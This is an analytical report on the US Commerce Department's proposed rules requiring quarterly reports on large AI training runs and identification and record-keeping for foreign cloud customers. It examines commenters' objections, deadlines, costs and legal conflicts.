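Even if BIS had greatly underestimated the reporting burden, reporting would have cost little compared with the training runs themselves. A run of 10²⁶ operations on 101,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization uses about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. If the burden had been ten times BIS's estimate, a company would have spent 3,333 hours a year on reporting. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is about $670,000, less than half a percent of the cost of one run. A start-up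 that could pay for such a run could also pay for the reports, despite SIIA's concern about start-ups. The stronger objection is that a small team's best engineers would have had to spend scarce time helping to write the answers.

The safety groups were more concerned about what could happen between reports. MIRI accepted the quarterly schedule but wanted firms to report important departures from their plans promptly, for example within one business week. It feared that a company might otherwise start a risky run just after filing. Under the draft's dates, a run that started on 16 April on a cluster at the threshold would end around 15 May, but the next notice would not be due until 15 July. If BIS sent questions that same day, the answers would be due on 14 August, about three months after the run ended.

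A company could do this lawfully only if, on 15 April, it had no plan for the run. That is unlikely, because a run on 100,000 chips takes long preparation. But BIS did not define "plan". Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, asked BIS to clarify when it would consider a project planned. An engineer's proposal might be enough, or a board decision might be needed. BIS did define "knowledge", using a definition from the export control rules that covers awareness that something will very probably happen. It could have defined a plan in the same way, but the proposed section does not use the word "knowledge" outside that definition.

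Other groups proposed different triggers for reports outside the quarterly schedule. Chaudhry wanted companies to disclose unforeseen dual-use capabilities within a week of discovery. Encode Justice wanted BIS to be able to ask questions in the two weeks before or after a large training run and in the two weeks before a model's release. It cited press reports that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a model, and that the team judged the model unsafe after its release. Under the quarterly schedule, BIS might have learned of this two and a half months later. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also asked in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that BIS be able to request reports at any time, since quarterly ones might miss sudden breakthroughs.

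These requests conflict less with the trade groups' requests than they seem to. Each notice covered the following six months, so a plan made well ahead would normally have appeared in two quarterly notices before the activity began. With notices twice a year, it would have appeared once, and the forecasts would still have covered the whole year. Annual notices would have left half of each year uncovered unless BIS also extended the forecast to twelve months, and annual reports with no other duty would have defeated the purpose of asking about plans. If firms had reported twice a year and also given prompt notice of new plans and dangerous discoveries, their routine work would have halved and BIS would have learned sooner about the events that concerned the safety groups.

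### Whether to count operations at all

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, raised a more basic objection to the thresholds in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024). It called computing power a poor measure of risk because a model that took enormous computing power to train may be harmless, while a more efficient one may be dangerous. The center wanted BIS to set thresholds for performance instead, as the AI Safety Institute, another part of Commerce, had done in draft guidelines that assessed risk by what models could do.

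A performance threshold could not have triggered the advance notices at the center of BIS's proposal, because a company cannot measure the performance of a model that does not exist yet. It can estimate the operations in a training run six months ahead, since it knows roughly how large the model will be and how much data it will use. BIS could still have used a performance threshold to decide which finished models to ask more about. Including a harmless model would also have done limited damage, since the company would have had to complete some paperwork but could have continued training.

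Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, and it becomes more likely as methods improve. MIRI cited research finding that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match the performance of a 10²⁶ model with an eighth of the operations, 1.25 × 10²⁵, and would have nothing to report. MIRI added that fine-tuning can greatly improve a model at little cost, and that a model can also become more capable by using more computing power to answer questions, as OpenAI's o1 had recently shown. The training threshold would not have counted that computing power. MIRI still supported the threshold as the best measure available, provided that BIS revised it regularly.

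BIS had promised to update the thresholds but set no dates. Encode Justice asked for revisions twice a year, and Mozilla suggested a "minimum update cycle of six months". MIRI expected that BIS might have to lower the thresholds to keep up with more efficient training, while Mozilla wanted the rule to stay focused on frontier models, which could mean raising the thresholds as ordinary models grew. BIS expected that updates might limit the number of additional companies covered. A rising threshold made sense for finding the country's largest developers, but the threshold had to fall if the rule was meant to find every model with a certain dangerous ability. BIS had given both purposes in its preamble, so it would eventually have had to choose between them or use two thresholds.

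Mozilla and the Center for Data Innovation also worried about open-source projects, whose contributors may live in many countries and whose models may have no clear owner. The question about who possesses a model's weights fits such projects badly, since anyone can download them. But downloading weights was not an applicable activity. The reporting duty applied to whoever conducted a run of more than 10²⁶ operations or acquired a very large cluster, and a project that spends $140 million on training will usually have someone who signs the contract for the chips. A run that many volunteers conducted together on their own machines would be harder, and BIS had no answer for who would report it.

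### What became of the proposal

BIS issued no final rule in the little over three months between the comment deadline of 11 October 2024 and the change of president. An agency normally answers comments when it issues the final rule. Trump then revoked Biden's order, which contained the instruction BIS had been carrying out. BIS had proposed to cite that order as part of the legal authority for part 702, alongside the Defense Production Act and a 2012 executive order that delegates powers under the Act. Any attempt to revive the section would have to rely on the Act and the 2012 order.

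No company has ever had to send a quarterly notice under the proposed section 702.7. Part 702 still ended at section 702.6 on 20 July 2026, according to *Title 15* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations. BIS made extensive changes to its chip rules that November, but part 702 is not among the ten parts amended in its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

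## Keeping cloud customer records under the proposed identification rule

The draft cloud rule of January 2024 would have required firms to keep the evidence behind their answers, which neither the survey nor the quarterly proposal did. Each US cloud provider would have had to keep its file on a foreign customer for at least two years after the customer left. Providers would have sent BIS yearly certifications and the reports on AI training, but would otherwise have kept the files themselves until an investigator asked for them.

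### Attackers who leave before the subpoena arrives

The rule began with Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on the last full day of his first term. Insurance Journal's *Trump Order Allows Government to Block Use of U.S. Cloud Services* (2021) reported that observers saw it as a response to the SolarWinds campaign, in which hackers infected a software company's products and targeted government agencies, among others. The order itself only gave Commerce 180 days to propose regulations, although Trump's national security adviser announced in *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien* (2021) that it closed a long-standing loophole. Commerce first asked for public comments in September 2021, two months after the deadline, and proposed the rule more than two years after that.

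Foreign hackers exploited a loophole by renting American servers, which were easy to replace and made their traffic appear to come from inside the United States. *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a security think tank, describes attackers who set up, use and drop accounts faster than anyone can investigate them. By the time investigators have traced an attack to a server and subpoenaed the provider, the hacker may have destroyed the evidence. The provider may have little more than an email address and a payment method, which commenters told BIS in 2021 were all that providers normally required. If the hacker rented through a foreign reseller, there may be no record of identity at all.

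In section 4.2(d) of Executive Order 14110, Biden told Commerce to require US providers to ensure that their foreign resellers also verified foreign customers. Section 4.2(c) added the requirement for reports on AI training. BIS combined both presidents' instructions in one proposed rule.

### Telling American customers from foreign ones

Under proposed section 7.302, every US provider would have to write and follow a Customer Identification Program (CIP), a set of procedures suited to its size, products and risks. A US reseller could adopt the CIP of the provider it bought from.

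The program had to establish whether an applicant and all of its beneficial owners were US persons. If they were, the rest of the rule did not apply to the account. As in the later quarterly proposal, an individual was a US person if they were a citizen, a permanent resident or present in the country. A Brazilian student in Boston and an American living in Berlin would both have been US persons, so a passport or location alone would not always have settled the question.

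A beneficial owner was an individual who exercised substantial control over the customer, or who owned or controlled at least 25 percent of it. For example, a Delaware start-up might belong to two founders in Texas, with 35 percent each, and a Canadian investor in Toronto, with 30 percent. The company is a US person but the investor is not, so the provider would have had to identify the investor, verify the investor's identity and keep the records. If the investor had held only 24 percent and had no substantial control, the investor would not have counted as a beneficial owner, and the account would have been outside the rule.

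BIS did not define "substantial control" and asked for comments on its meaning. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud, web hosting and domain name companies, replied that providers rarely ask who owns their customers and that many companies treat this information as confidential. It also read the definition of a beneficial owner as covering people who control a firm that holds the 25 percent stake, which would have required providers to investigate at least one more layer of ownership.

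### Building the customer file

Before opening an account, the provider had to obtain at least the following from each foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner:

- full legal name or, for a business, every name it had traded under
- street address and the places from which the customer would use the service (an organization also had to say where it was formed and name its beneficial owners)
- means and source of payment, such as a card number, an account number or a cryptocurrency wallet
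- email address
- telephone number
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access.

The last item is a log of accesses, which starts only when the account opens and grows for as long as the customer stays. BIS linked it to continuing checks on who controlled the account. It may be the most useful item for an investigator, but it is also the most intrusive, because it shows when a customer worked and roughly where.

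Trump's order listed a national identification number among the minimum records. The Bureau of Industry and Security left the number out of its proposed rule after public comments convinced the agency that verifying such numbers would be unduly burdensome and was not needed to establish identity.

The provider then had to verify the information well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It could use documents, other methods, or both, and BIS did not say which documents were good enough. If those checks failed or raised doubts about an organization, the provider might have to look into the individuals behind it, including those who signed for the account.

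Each program also had to say what the provider would do when it could not verify a customer, including when to refuse an account, on what terms the customer could use one while checks continued, and when to close the account or monitor it more closely. It also had to offer some redress to genuine customers who could not prove their identity. Letting customers use an account during checks conflicts with the requirement to verify them before opening one, and BIS asked for comments on whether to allow earlier access. A provisional account could be enough for an attacker who needs a server for only one afternoon.

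### What the provider had to keep, and until when

For each foreign customer or beneficial owner, the proposed rule would have required the provider to keep all the identifying information, a copy or description of any document it had relied on, a description of other checks and their results, and an explanation of how it had resolved any substantial discrepancy. A provider could therefore have described a customer's passport instead of storing a scan that could be stolen.

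The provider would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the date the account was "closed or the date the Account was last accessed". If a design studio in Lisbon had last logged in on 14 March 2025 and closed its account on 30 June, the two years would have ended on 14 March 2027 counting from the last login, or on 30 June 2027 counting from the closure.

- Counting from the last access, the provider could delete the file after 14 March 2027.
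- Counting from the closure, it could delete the file after 30 June 2027.

BIS did not say which date applied, so a cautious provider would have waited until the end of June to delete the file. It could also have kept the file longer, since the draft set a minimum period but no maximum. The two years began only when the customer left or stopped using the account, so providers would have had to keep the early records of long-term customers the longest. If the studio had stayed for ten years, the provider would have had to keep its first access records for about twelve.

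Counting the retention period from the last access creates a weakness with dormant accounts. If the studio had stopped logging in without closing its account, the provider might have deleted the customer file in March 2027 while the account stayed open. A hacker with a stolen password could then have used an account with no customer file. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, criminals already trade stolen cloud credentials, often for dormant accounts. BIS asked whether providers should collect the information again when a foreign person returned to an account after more than two years.

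The clause also gave no starting date for keeping records on applicants the provider had turned away, because they had no account to close or access. BIS set no period for keeping the file on a suspicious applicant, even though it might have been useful to investigators.

### Who could see the file

The program had to include methods to prevent unauthorized third parties, and employees without a need to know, from accessing the records. BIS listed "encryption and/or other methods", so encryption was optional. Providers could still share security practices and threat information with one another and with industry consortia.

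A second exception was much wider. Trump's order allowed third parties to see the information only if their access was both consistent with the order and allowed by law. BIS wrote that access had to be consistent with the rule "or lawful". Read literally, this would have permitted any sharing that no other law forbade, including selling customer details to an advertiser wherever privacy law allowed it. The "or" was probably a drafting error, because it would have removed most of the limit on sharing.

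BIS designed the customer file for outside investigators, and its stated purpose was to "facilitate law enforcement requests for such records". The draft gave police no new power to demand the records, so they would have used existing legal process, such as a subpoena. Under the rule, though, the provider would have had records to produce, stored where the attacker could not easily destroy them.

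BIS chose two years because it thought law enforcement needed that long to get the records of an account suspected of hosting malicious activity. It called this a preliminary finding, offered no data on how long investigations take, and asked whether there were other ways to preserve access. If an attack from the Lisbon account in March 2025 were discovered in July 2027, the provider could already have deleted the file under either way of counting the two years.

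### Collecting Americans' data in order to exclude them

The proposed rule was aimed at foreign customers, so providers would have to check every customer to know who was foreign. BIS was inconsistent about how much information they would have to collect from Americans. It said in the preamble that providers would collect the minimum data from all prospective customers, but the text of the rule required the full list of data only for foreign ones. Providers could decide what to ask everyone else, though they would have to use reasonable diligence to check anyone who claimed to be a US person.

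A photographer in Ohio who wants to rent a server might tick a box to say that she is American, and the provider would check this by asking for her address, her card details and perhaps her driver's license. Once the provider was satisfied, her account would fall outside the rule, which would not require the provider to keep or delete the information it had collected. On a literal reading, the provider would not have to restrict access to her details either, because the access limits covered only records made and kept under the rule. She would then have less protection than the studio in Lisbon. BIS asked whether it should require secure deletion for accounts that belonged only to US persons.

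In practice, providers might well have kept her details. The trade group CCIA (2024) expected them to do so in case of an audit. The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, warned that providers would risk civil and criminal penalties if they failed to collect information from their American users. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, so providers were safer asking for too much information than too little.

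Both trade groups also argued that BIS lacked the legal power to do this. IEEPA, the emergency powers law behind the proposal, lets the government regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest, and an American signing up for a cloud account is not such a transaction. This argument is stronger against the preamble than against the text of the rule. If Congress allows the government to regulate foreign accounts, the government can hardly avoid some check to separate them from domestic ones, but collecting a full set of data from every American is much harder to justify.

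Their second argument relied on the same law, which bars the government from regulating the exchange of "informational materials" across borders, even indirectly. BIS had left the rule open to this argument by stating that it covered content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to readers, and proxy services, which relay users' traffic. Both services mainly carry information. Limiting the rule to rented servers would have weakened the argument and still covered the abuse BIS described.

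The Internet Infrastructure Coalition proposed a safe harbor, a set of conditions that would guarantee a provider's compliance. Providers of business-grade services could treat a customer as American based on a US IP address, a US billing address or the customer's own statement. Mass-market services would be exempt. The proposal would spare most Americans further questions, but it would also admit most attackers. A hacker could rent one server in Virginia and use its IP address to pass as American with other providers. The coalition's better suggestion was to vary the checks according to the computing power offered and the likelihood of misuse. BIS's call for "risk-based" programs seems to allow this, but BIS did not assure providers that it would accept their judgment.

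### Whether foreign resellers had to keep records for two years

BIS worded the two-year clause as a duty of "U.S. IaaS providers", but the records it covered included those of customers who bought from a foreign reseller. If a reseller in Singapore bought capacity from a US provider and rented part of it to a customer in Jakarta, a literal reading would have required the provider to keep the file on that customer, with whom it had never dealt. To do so, the provider would have needed the reseller's customer data. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition pointed out that resellers guard this data closely because sharing it with a supplier could undercut their business.

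Other parts of the draft suggest that the reseller had to keep the file. In the section on the rule's purpose, BIS wrote that US providers would keep records and require their foreign resellers "to do the same". It also told providers to ensure that each foreign reseller had a program meeting the record-keeping paragraph, which contains the two-year clause. The draft is therefore better read as requiring the Singapore reseller to keep the Jakarta file for two years and the US provider to make sure it did. BIS could have removed the doubt by adding "and foreign resellers" to the clause.

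The duty would have depended on the provider's control over the reseller. If the provider received evidence that the reseller was not following its program, the provider would have had to take steps to close the reseller's account. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

Even if a reseller in Singapore kept perfect records, an American subpoena might have no force there. The draft did not require resellers to answer American investigators, who might have needed help from the local authorities. Those authorities could also have demanded the records for themselves. CCIA feared that some foreign governments would use such records, or copy the rule, to find dissidents, journalists and human rights workers. The risk would have been greatest where the local police were least likely to help American investigators,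 so extending the rule to resellers could have created records more useful to a repressive government than to the FBI.

### Objections to keeping the data

BIS published the draft with replies to 21 comments from 2021, many of which raised the same concerns as the 2024 comments.

Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* warned that large stores of customer data would attract government orders and cyberattacks. CCIA pointed to sixteen comprehensive state privacy laws and to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits companies to the data they need. It also argued that the rule conflicted with a Justice Department plan to keep Americans' sensitive data away from hostile countries, because the rule would create more of that data to steal. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, added that European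 regulators already distrusted American cloud companies because US agencies could obtain their data, and that European competitors could advertise that they did not ask customers for identifying information.

BIS replied that it had tried to write the rule so that such laws either did not protect the information or had an exemption that applied. It did not say which information or which exemptions, so a provider with European customers could not have relied on this reply. BIS made a more substantial concession by dropping the national identification number. Many commenters in 2021, however, had supported record-keeping across a wide range of services, and many wanted American police to regain access to domain registration data that had become harder to get under the GDPR.

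The dispute over cost was about how many firms and accounts the rule covered. BIS estimated that it would affect 25 to 1,837 firms. The lower figure was a core group of cloud providers, and the upper one added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although BIS thought most did not resell cloud services. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition gave very different numbers.

| | BIS | Internet Infrastructure Coalition |
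|---|---|---|
| Firms affected | 25 to 1,837 | Over 17,000 in the census category it considered closest |
| New accounts to check | 100 to 1,000 per firm each year | Many orders of magnitude more, given nearly 200 million live websites |
| Cost of one check | $39, for 20 minutes' work | $500 to $4,500, from a survey of banks |
| Cost of setting up a program | $9,440, for 80 hours' work | Over $1 million and a year of engineering at a smaller company |

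BIS put the total cost at between about $271,000 and $172 million a year. The lower figure is not credible because it assumes that a typical provider opens 100 accounts a year that need checking, in a market that BIS described as dominated by four large companies. If one of them opened a million foreign accounts in a year, checking them at $39 each would cost $39 million. BIS also said a provider would need a secure record-keeping system, but it priced only the staff time spent on each new account. It left out the cost of storing and protecting the files, which is the part most closely tied to the two-year clause.

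Some of the coalition's numbers are too high. Banks in the survey took 31 to 210 days to complete one review, a range that cannot apply to opening an ordinary online account. The count of 17,000 firms includes web hosts and data processors that may not let customers run their own software. Large providers would probably have automated most checks and paid much less than $39 for each. Small firms would have had a harder time, but BIS declined to exempt them because an attacker can use a small provider's servers as easily as a large one's.

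### Whether the files would have caught anyone

The most damaging evidence against the rule came from the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which concluded in September 2023 that verifying foreign customers would be "unlikely to decrease" abuse of American infrastructure. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, CCIA and Voci all cited the committee's report. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), a joint letter from industry groups, also predicted that the program would do little for national security and would take effort away from measures that worked.

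The commenters said attackers could get around the rule by opening accounts with stolen identities, breaking into genuine customers' accounts, or renting from providers in other countries. The advisory committee expected demand for stolen identities to grow. CCIA gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that works through compromised routers and cameras and so does not need to rent a server. The attackers' speed was another problem. Voci cited a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that in 2023 intruders took an average of 62 minutes to spread from the first machine they compromised.

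These are good reasons to doubt that the rule would have prevented many attacks, but they are less persuasive about its other aim, which was to help investigators afterward. A file opened under a stolen name still contains a payment trail and a log of access times. An investigator who finds that three accounts under three names used the same cryptocurrency wallet can link them even if the names are false. Providers already collect some of this information, so the rule would have ensured that all of them had it and kept it for two years. Nobody had measured how much that would help. The committee said it had seen no rigorous studies of ways to tell domestic abusers from foreign ones, which weakens its own prediction as well as BIS's case. BIS admitted that it lacked the data to put a value on the rule's benefits.

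Voci proposed applying the rule only to customers from countries of concern, or at least exempting customers from allied countries. Either change would have reduced friction with Europe and the number of customer files, but an attacker could have avoided the rule by using a stolen Canadian identity.

Most of the industry preferred an alternative in BIS's draft. A provider could apply for an exemption by setting up an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program to detect and respond to suspicious behavior, such as unusual account activity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) described this option as promising, provided that BIS specified the program's minimum elements, gave firms time to build one and set fair procedures for withdrawing an exemption. The draft set no deadline for deciding applications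 and allowed the Secretary of Commerce to revoke an exemption at any time, so a firm could have spent heavily on a deterrence program and still needed an identification program.

The exemption would also have removed the duty to keep customer files, because it covered all of section 7.302, including the two-year clause. BIS would have considered an applicant's voluntary cooperation with law enforcement, but an exempt provider could still have deleted a customer's details the day after stopping an attack and closing the account. Monitoring is probably the better way to stop an attack in progress, but if the largest providers had all obtained exemptions, investigators would again have depended on whatever records those companies chose to keep.

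## Reporting to Commerce under the proposed cloud rule

Under the proposed cloud rule, providers would have kept their customer files but sent some information to the Commerce Department. Each provider would have had to certify once a year that its identification program met the rule, and to hand over the written program if Commerce asked for it. It would also have had to report whenever it knew that a foreign customer was arranging to train a large AI model. Only these reports would have routinely given Commerce a named customer's details.

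### The yearly certification

The certification form in proposed section 7.304 was mostly about the provider. The provider had to describe how it verified foreign customers, how it learned of changes in their ownership, which tools it used to detect malicious activity, and how it made foreign resellers run their own identification programs. It also had to state how many customers it had and how many employees served them, describe its business in foreign countries, and list every foreign reseller.

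Commerce might have learned from the form that a provider had 40,000 customers and rented servers in Brazil, but not who the Brazilian customers were. The form asked about individual accounts only if they belonged to foreign customers whom the provider had not managed to verify. For each such account, the provider would have had to give the date it opened the account, its timetable for verifying the customer, the date it would close the account if verification failed, and its plan to stop the customer from opening another. It would also have had to give "any other information available" on the nature of the account, which could have included personal details even though the form did not ask for a name.

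The draft rule required a new provider to certify before it opened its first foreign account. A provider that first certified on 10 March 2026 could have sent its next certification between 9 January and 10 March 2027. Between certifications, a provider would have had to tell Commerce about significant changes to its business, corporate structure or program, but the draft set no deadline for these notices.

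In the preamble to the proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that providers would state how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer and how often they had refused to open an account. The rule's text, however, required them only to attest that they had tracked the failures and recorded how each one ended. Under that wording, a provider could have kept the total in its own files, and the draft set no period for keeping it.

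Providers would also have had to collect the same information from each foreign reseller and send it to Commerce every year. A reseller in Singapore would have had to tell its American supplier how many customers it had, what it sold in each country and which accounts it could not verify. Even without customers' names, the supplier could have used this information to decide which of the reseller's markets to enter itself.

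BIS expected 500 notifications, each reviewed by two employees for ten hours apiece, which comes to 10,000 hours of work, or about five full-time jobs. BIS put the cost at $409,200, but its own hourly rate of $102.30 gives $1,023,000. Even at the higher cost, reviewers would have been reading descriptions of procedures, so a provider that wrote a good description but checked its customers badly could have passed.

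### What Commerce could ask for

Commerce could check the descriptions by requesting the written identification programs themselves. Under sections 7.303 and 7.305, a provider would have ten calendar days from the request to produce its own program or a foreign reseller's. If Commerce found defects, it would list them and set a reasonable time for the provider to fix them and resubmit the program.

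Commerce could also assess a provider's compliance every year, or whenever it judged the provider risky, for example because foreign hackers were likely to use the service or a foreign person was likely to use it to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. Commerce could then recommend changes, and if the provider ignored them, Commerce had a further reason to investigate.

The draft let Commerce request an audit of a provider's "processes and procedures", but gave it no express power to demand customer files or enter the provider's premises. The draft did not specify who would conduct the audit, and BIS asked for comments on whether to require internal or third-party audits. The choice affects who sees customer data, because an auditor can hardly check whether a provider verifies its customers without opening some of their files.

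Section 7.307 would have let the Secretary of Commerce respond to repeated attacks by ordering providers to refuse or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for people in an entire foreign jurisdiction. An order would have lasted up to 365 days unless the Secretary extended it, but providers would not have had to obey until 180 days after the decision, so an unextended order would have bound them for about half a year at most. The preamble instead gave a delay of 30 days after publication. Either delay was too long to stop an individual hacker, so the power would have been useful mainly against resellers that kept serving hackers.

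### When a provider had to report AI training

Section 7.308 required a report when a provider had "knowledge" of a covered transaction. As in the quarterly proposal, knowledge included awareness that something was highly probable. A provider that deliberately avoided the facts also counted as knowing them.

A transaction was covered if it was by, for or on behalf of a foreign person and "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with potential capabilities for malicious cyber activity. The customer did not need to have any bad intentions. A Danish university training a model to translate medical records would have been reportable if the model met the technical conditions. BIS gave four examples:

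- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on a US provider's machines, and the model's specifications meet the conditions.
- A US company invests in a foreign company and pays partly in computing credits. It has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model.
- A US company agrees to train a model for a foreign company. The planned model does not meet the conditions, but after training starts, a change in the procedure or new evidence about the model's abilities suggests that it will. The transaction becomes reportable at that point.
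- A US company trains a model for a foreign company on machines housed in a third company's building. The company doing the training must report it, and the owner of the building need not.

The draft did not make anyone wait for Commerce's approval. A provider could sign the agreement, start the run and report it afterward.

### What the report contained

The report would have contained most of the customer file, including means of payment and the account access log. It would also have identified the ultimate beneficial owner and where the training request came from.

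The provider then had to report the training run's estimated number of operations, its expected start and completion dates, and training practices, including "the model of the primary AI used in the training run accelerators". BIS seems to have put these words in the wrong order, and presumably meant the model of chip. The provider also had to describe the policies that protected the trained weights and report any security incident of the past four years in which someone gained unauthorized access to weights or source code.

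A provider would not know all of this from renting out machines. Suppose a customer rents 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days. The chips would perform about 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations at 40 percent of their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, and about 7.7 × 10²⁵ at 30 percent. The provider knows the number of chips and the rental period, but whether the run passes 10²⁶ operations depends on how efficiently the customer uses the chips.

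The security questions were even harder to answer, because BIS did not say whether they covered the provider's policies and incidents or the developer's. If they covered the developer's, the provider would have had to ask a foreign company for four years of its security history and then certify that the report was "true, correct, and complete".

BIS estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average. That might be enough to copy a customer's details from the file, but not to obtain and check the rest.

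Commerce could ask follow-up questions, including about national security risks, and the provider had 15 days to answer. A provider that discovered an error in a report also had 15 days to correct it. The duty to correct errors never expired, but section 7.308 didn't say how long a provider had to keep the report or the evidence behind it. The two-year rule covered only identification records, so a provider could have deleted the calculation of how large a customer's training run would be while keeping proof of the customer's identity.

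### A training run sold through a reseller

Suppose a reseller in Singapore buys capacity from a US provider. On 1 March it agrees to rent machines to a developer in Jakarta for a model that it knows meets the technical conditions. The reseller must report to the provider within 15 days, by 16 March. The provider must file the report with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction, by 31 March.

The report could arrive too late to give any warning. A run of 10²⁶ operations on a cluster at the 10²⁰ threshold can take about 29 days. If the Jakarta developer started on 1 March, it would finish around 30 March, one day before the provider's deadline.

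The two deadlines fit together less well if the reseller learns only later what its customer is training. If it finds out on 10 April, its 15 days can run from that date, but the provider's 30 days still run from the transaction.

| Deadline | Reseller knows on 1 March | Reseller finds out on 10 April |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller reports to the provider | 16 March | 25 April |
| Provider reports to Commerce, counting 30 days from the transaction | 31 March | 31 March |
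| Provider reports to Commerce, counting 15 days from the day it receives the reseller's report | 31 March | 10 May |

In the second case, the provider's 30-day deadline passes before the reseller knows it has anything to report. BIS also set a general deadline for providers of 15 days from a covered transaction or from learning of it. If the provider received the reseller's report on the last permitted day, this would give it until 10 May. Applying the general deadline here is the sensible reading, but BIS did not write it into the paragraph on resellers.

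If the US provider found evidence that the reseller was failing to report, the proposal also required it to notify the reseller and ask for written confirmation that the reseller was complying or had fixed the problem. If the problem continued, the provider had to suspend service until the reseller gave adequate assurances. The reseller's customer data would have reached Commerce through the US provider.

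### Which models counted

A provider could not determine from the draft which models to report. BIS defined the category as models that either met the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model or had other "technical parameters of concern", and that could help with tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, tricking people into revealing passwords or spreading disinformation. It left the measurable conditions to later interpretive rules, and suggested that these conditions might include the amount of computing power used in the first stage of training. The proposed text does not include the interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Biden's order.

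The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a nonprofit that works on digital privacy, noted on 29 April 2024 that BIS had not yet issued these rules, and there is no sign that it did so later. BIS had little reason to issue them, since they would have interpreted a regulation that never took effect.

The center also objected that the definition in words had almost no limits. Many models could already write code that attackers might use, and nearly any model that generated text or images could produce disinformation. The center could not tell which large models would fall outside the definition, so any foreigner training one might have been reported.

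The center's objection is sound if meeting the technical conditions was only one way for a model to qualify under the definition. If it was the only way, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have excluded virtually every model in use in 2024. BIS wrote that a model "shall be considered" to qualify if it met the conditions, which allows either reading. BIS also called its future determination "binding", which favors the narrower reading, but it could have settled the question by adding a sentence.

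Leaving the conditions until later made some sense, because Biden had told Commerce to update them as the technology changed. But it meant nobody could comment usefully on how many customers the reports would cover. Agencies can generally issue interpretive rules without asking for comments first, so BIS could have widened the duty with little warning.

### Whether providers would have to watch their customers' work

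The duty to report depended on what a provider knew, but Section 7.308 contained no instruction to monitor workloads, the programs that customers run on rented machines. Commerce did, however, ask each provider to describe on the certification form the "mechanisms, services, software, systems, or tools" it used to detect a reportable training run. Commerce could take an answer of "none" into account when it chose whom to assess.

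There is a good case that providers could have complied without looking inside their customers' machines. Someone who wants tens of thousands of chips for two months has to negotiate a contract, and the provider can ask then what the chips are for and how many operations the buyer plans to run. In all of BIS's examples, the American company learns about the model from a deal or from doing the training itself, never from inspecting a customer's data.

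But a customer could lie in answer to contract questions. A provider might still notice from power use and network traffic, without reading the customer's data, that thousands of chips were running at a steady load and constantly exchanging data, as they do in training. Under the proposed rule's definition of knowledge, a provider that saw this pattern and chose not to ask about it might have counted as knowing about the training. Lawyers would probably have advised providers to monitor at least power use and network traffic.

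Monitoring by each provider would still have missed a developer who divided the work. Suppose a model needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and its developer does a third of the training at each of three providers, moving the partly trained model from one to the next. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, the model would be reportable. But each provider would see only 4 × 10²⁵ operations and would not know about the other two, so none would have a reason to report.

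Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported customer identification but advised BIS not to implement what they called the "AI model monitoring provisions" until it had persuaded allies to adopt complementary rules. Without such rules, a foreign developer that did not want to appear in an American report could have rented from a provider elsewhere. It might even have been able to rent from an American company's foreign subsidiary, because BIS excluded those subsidiaries from the definition of a US provider. A subsidiary that owned its machines abroad and did not resell its parent's service could have rented them out without reporting.

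### Whether the reports would have been lawful

The Center for Democracy & Technology made the more serious objection that the reports would force providers to break the law. The Stored Communications Act protects customer records held by companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, as most cloud providers do. Unless an exception applies, the government needs a subpoena, a court order or a warrant before such a company may hand over a customer's name, address or payment details. Access logs may require a court order. Section 7.308 would have made providers send all of this to Commerce without any legal process.

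BIS relied on IEEPA, but the center argued that its general terms could not override a detailed statute on this exact subject. The center also said the emergency exception did not apply, because it requires imminent danger of death or serious injury. It cited an article by Robert Litt, a former general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence, and Richard Salgado, a former Justice Department official who had also handled law enforcement requests at Google.

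BIS stated that its rule did not conflict with any federal rules, but it did not discuss the Act. The most promising solution was the Act's exception for consent. A developer renting 50,000 chips signs a contract with the provider, and that contract could include the developer's consent to the report. But the draft required providers only to tell customers about disclosures, not to get their consent. It is also uncertain whether a court would accept consent that the government had made a condition of doing business.

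The center suggested that the government use existing legal process, including subpoenas and national security letters, which are demands for records in terrorism and espionage investigations. These work only when investigators already know which provider or customer to ask about, but BIS wanted the reports to learn about customers it had never heard of. That need is a good reason for Congress to create an exception, but it does not show that BIS could create one by regulation. The center did not raise the same legal objection to the customer files, because keeping a file discloses nothing to the government.

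### The exemption for providers that police their own services

To earn the exemption for an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program, a provider had to list the warning signs relevant to its business, detect them, respond to them and keep the list up to date. A warning sign might be a suspicious identity document, unusual activity on an account or a complaint from a victim. Responses ranged from contacting the customer to closing the account and calling the police, though the provider could decide that no response was needed. Its board or a senior manager had to approve the program.

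BIS described the extent of the exemption in four different ways.

| Where the draft describes it | What the exemption lifts for a provider |
|---|---|
| Section 7.306(a) | Everything in the rule except AI training reports and enforcement |
| Section 7.306(b) | The identification program and the yearly certification |
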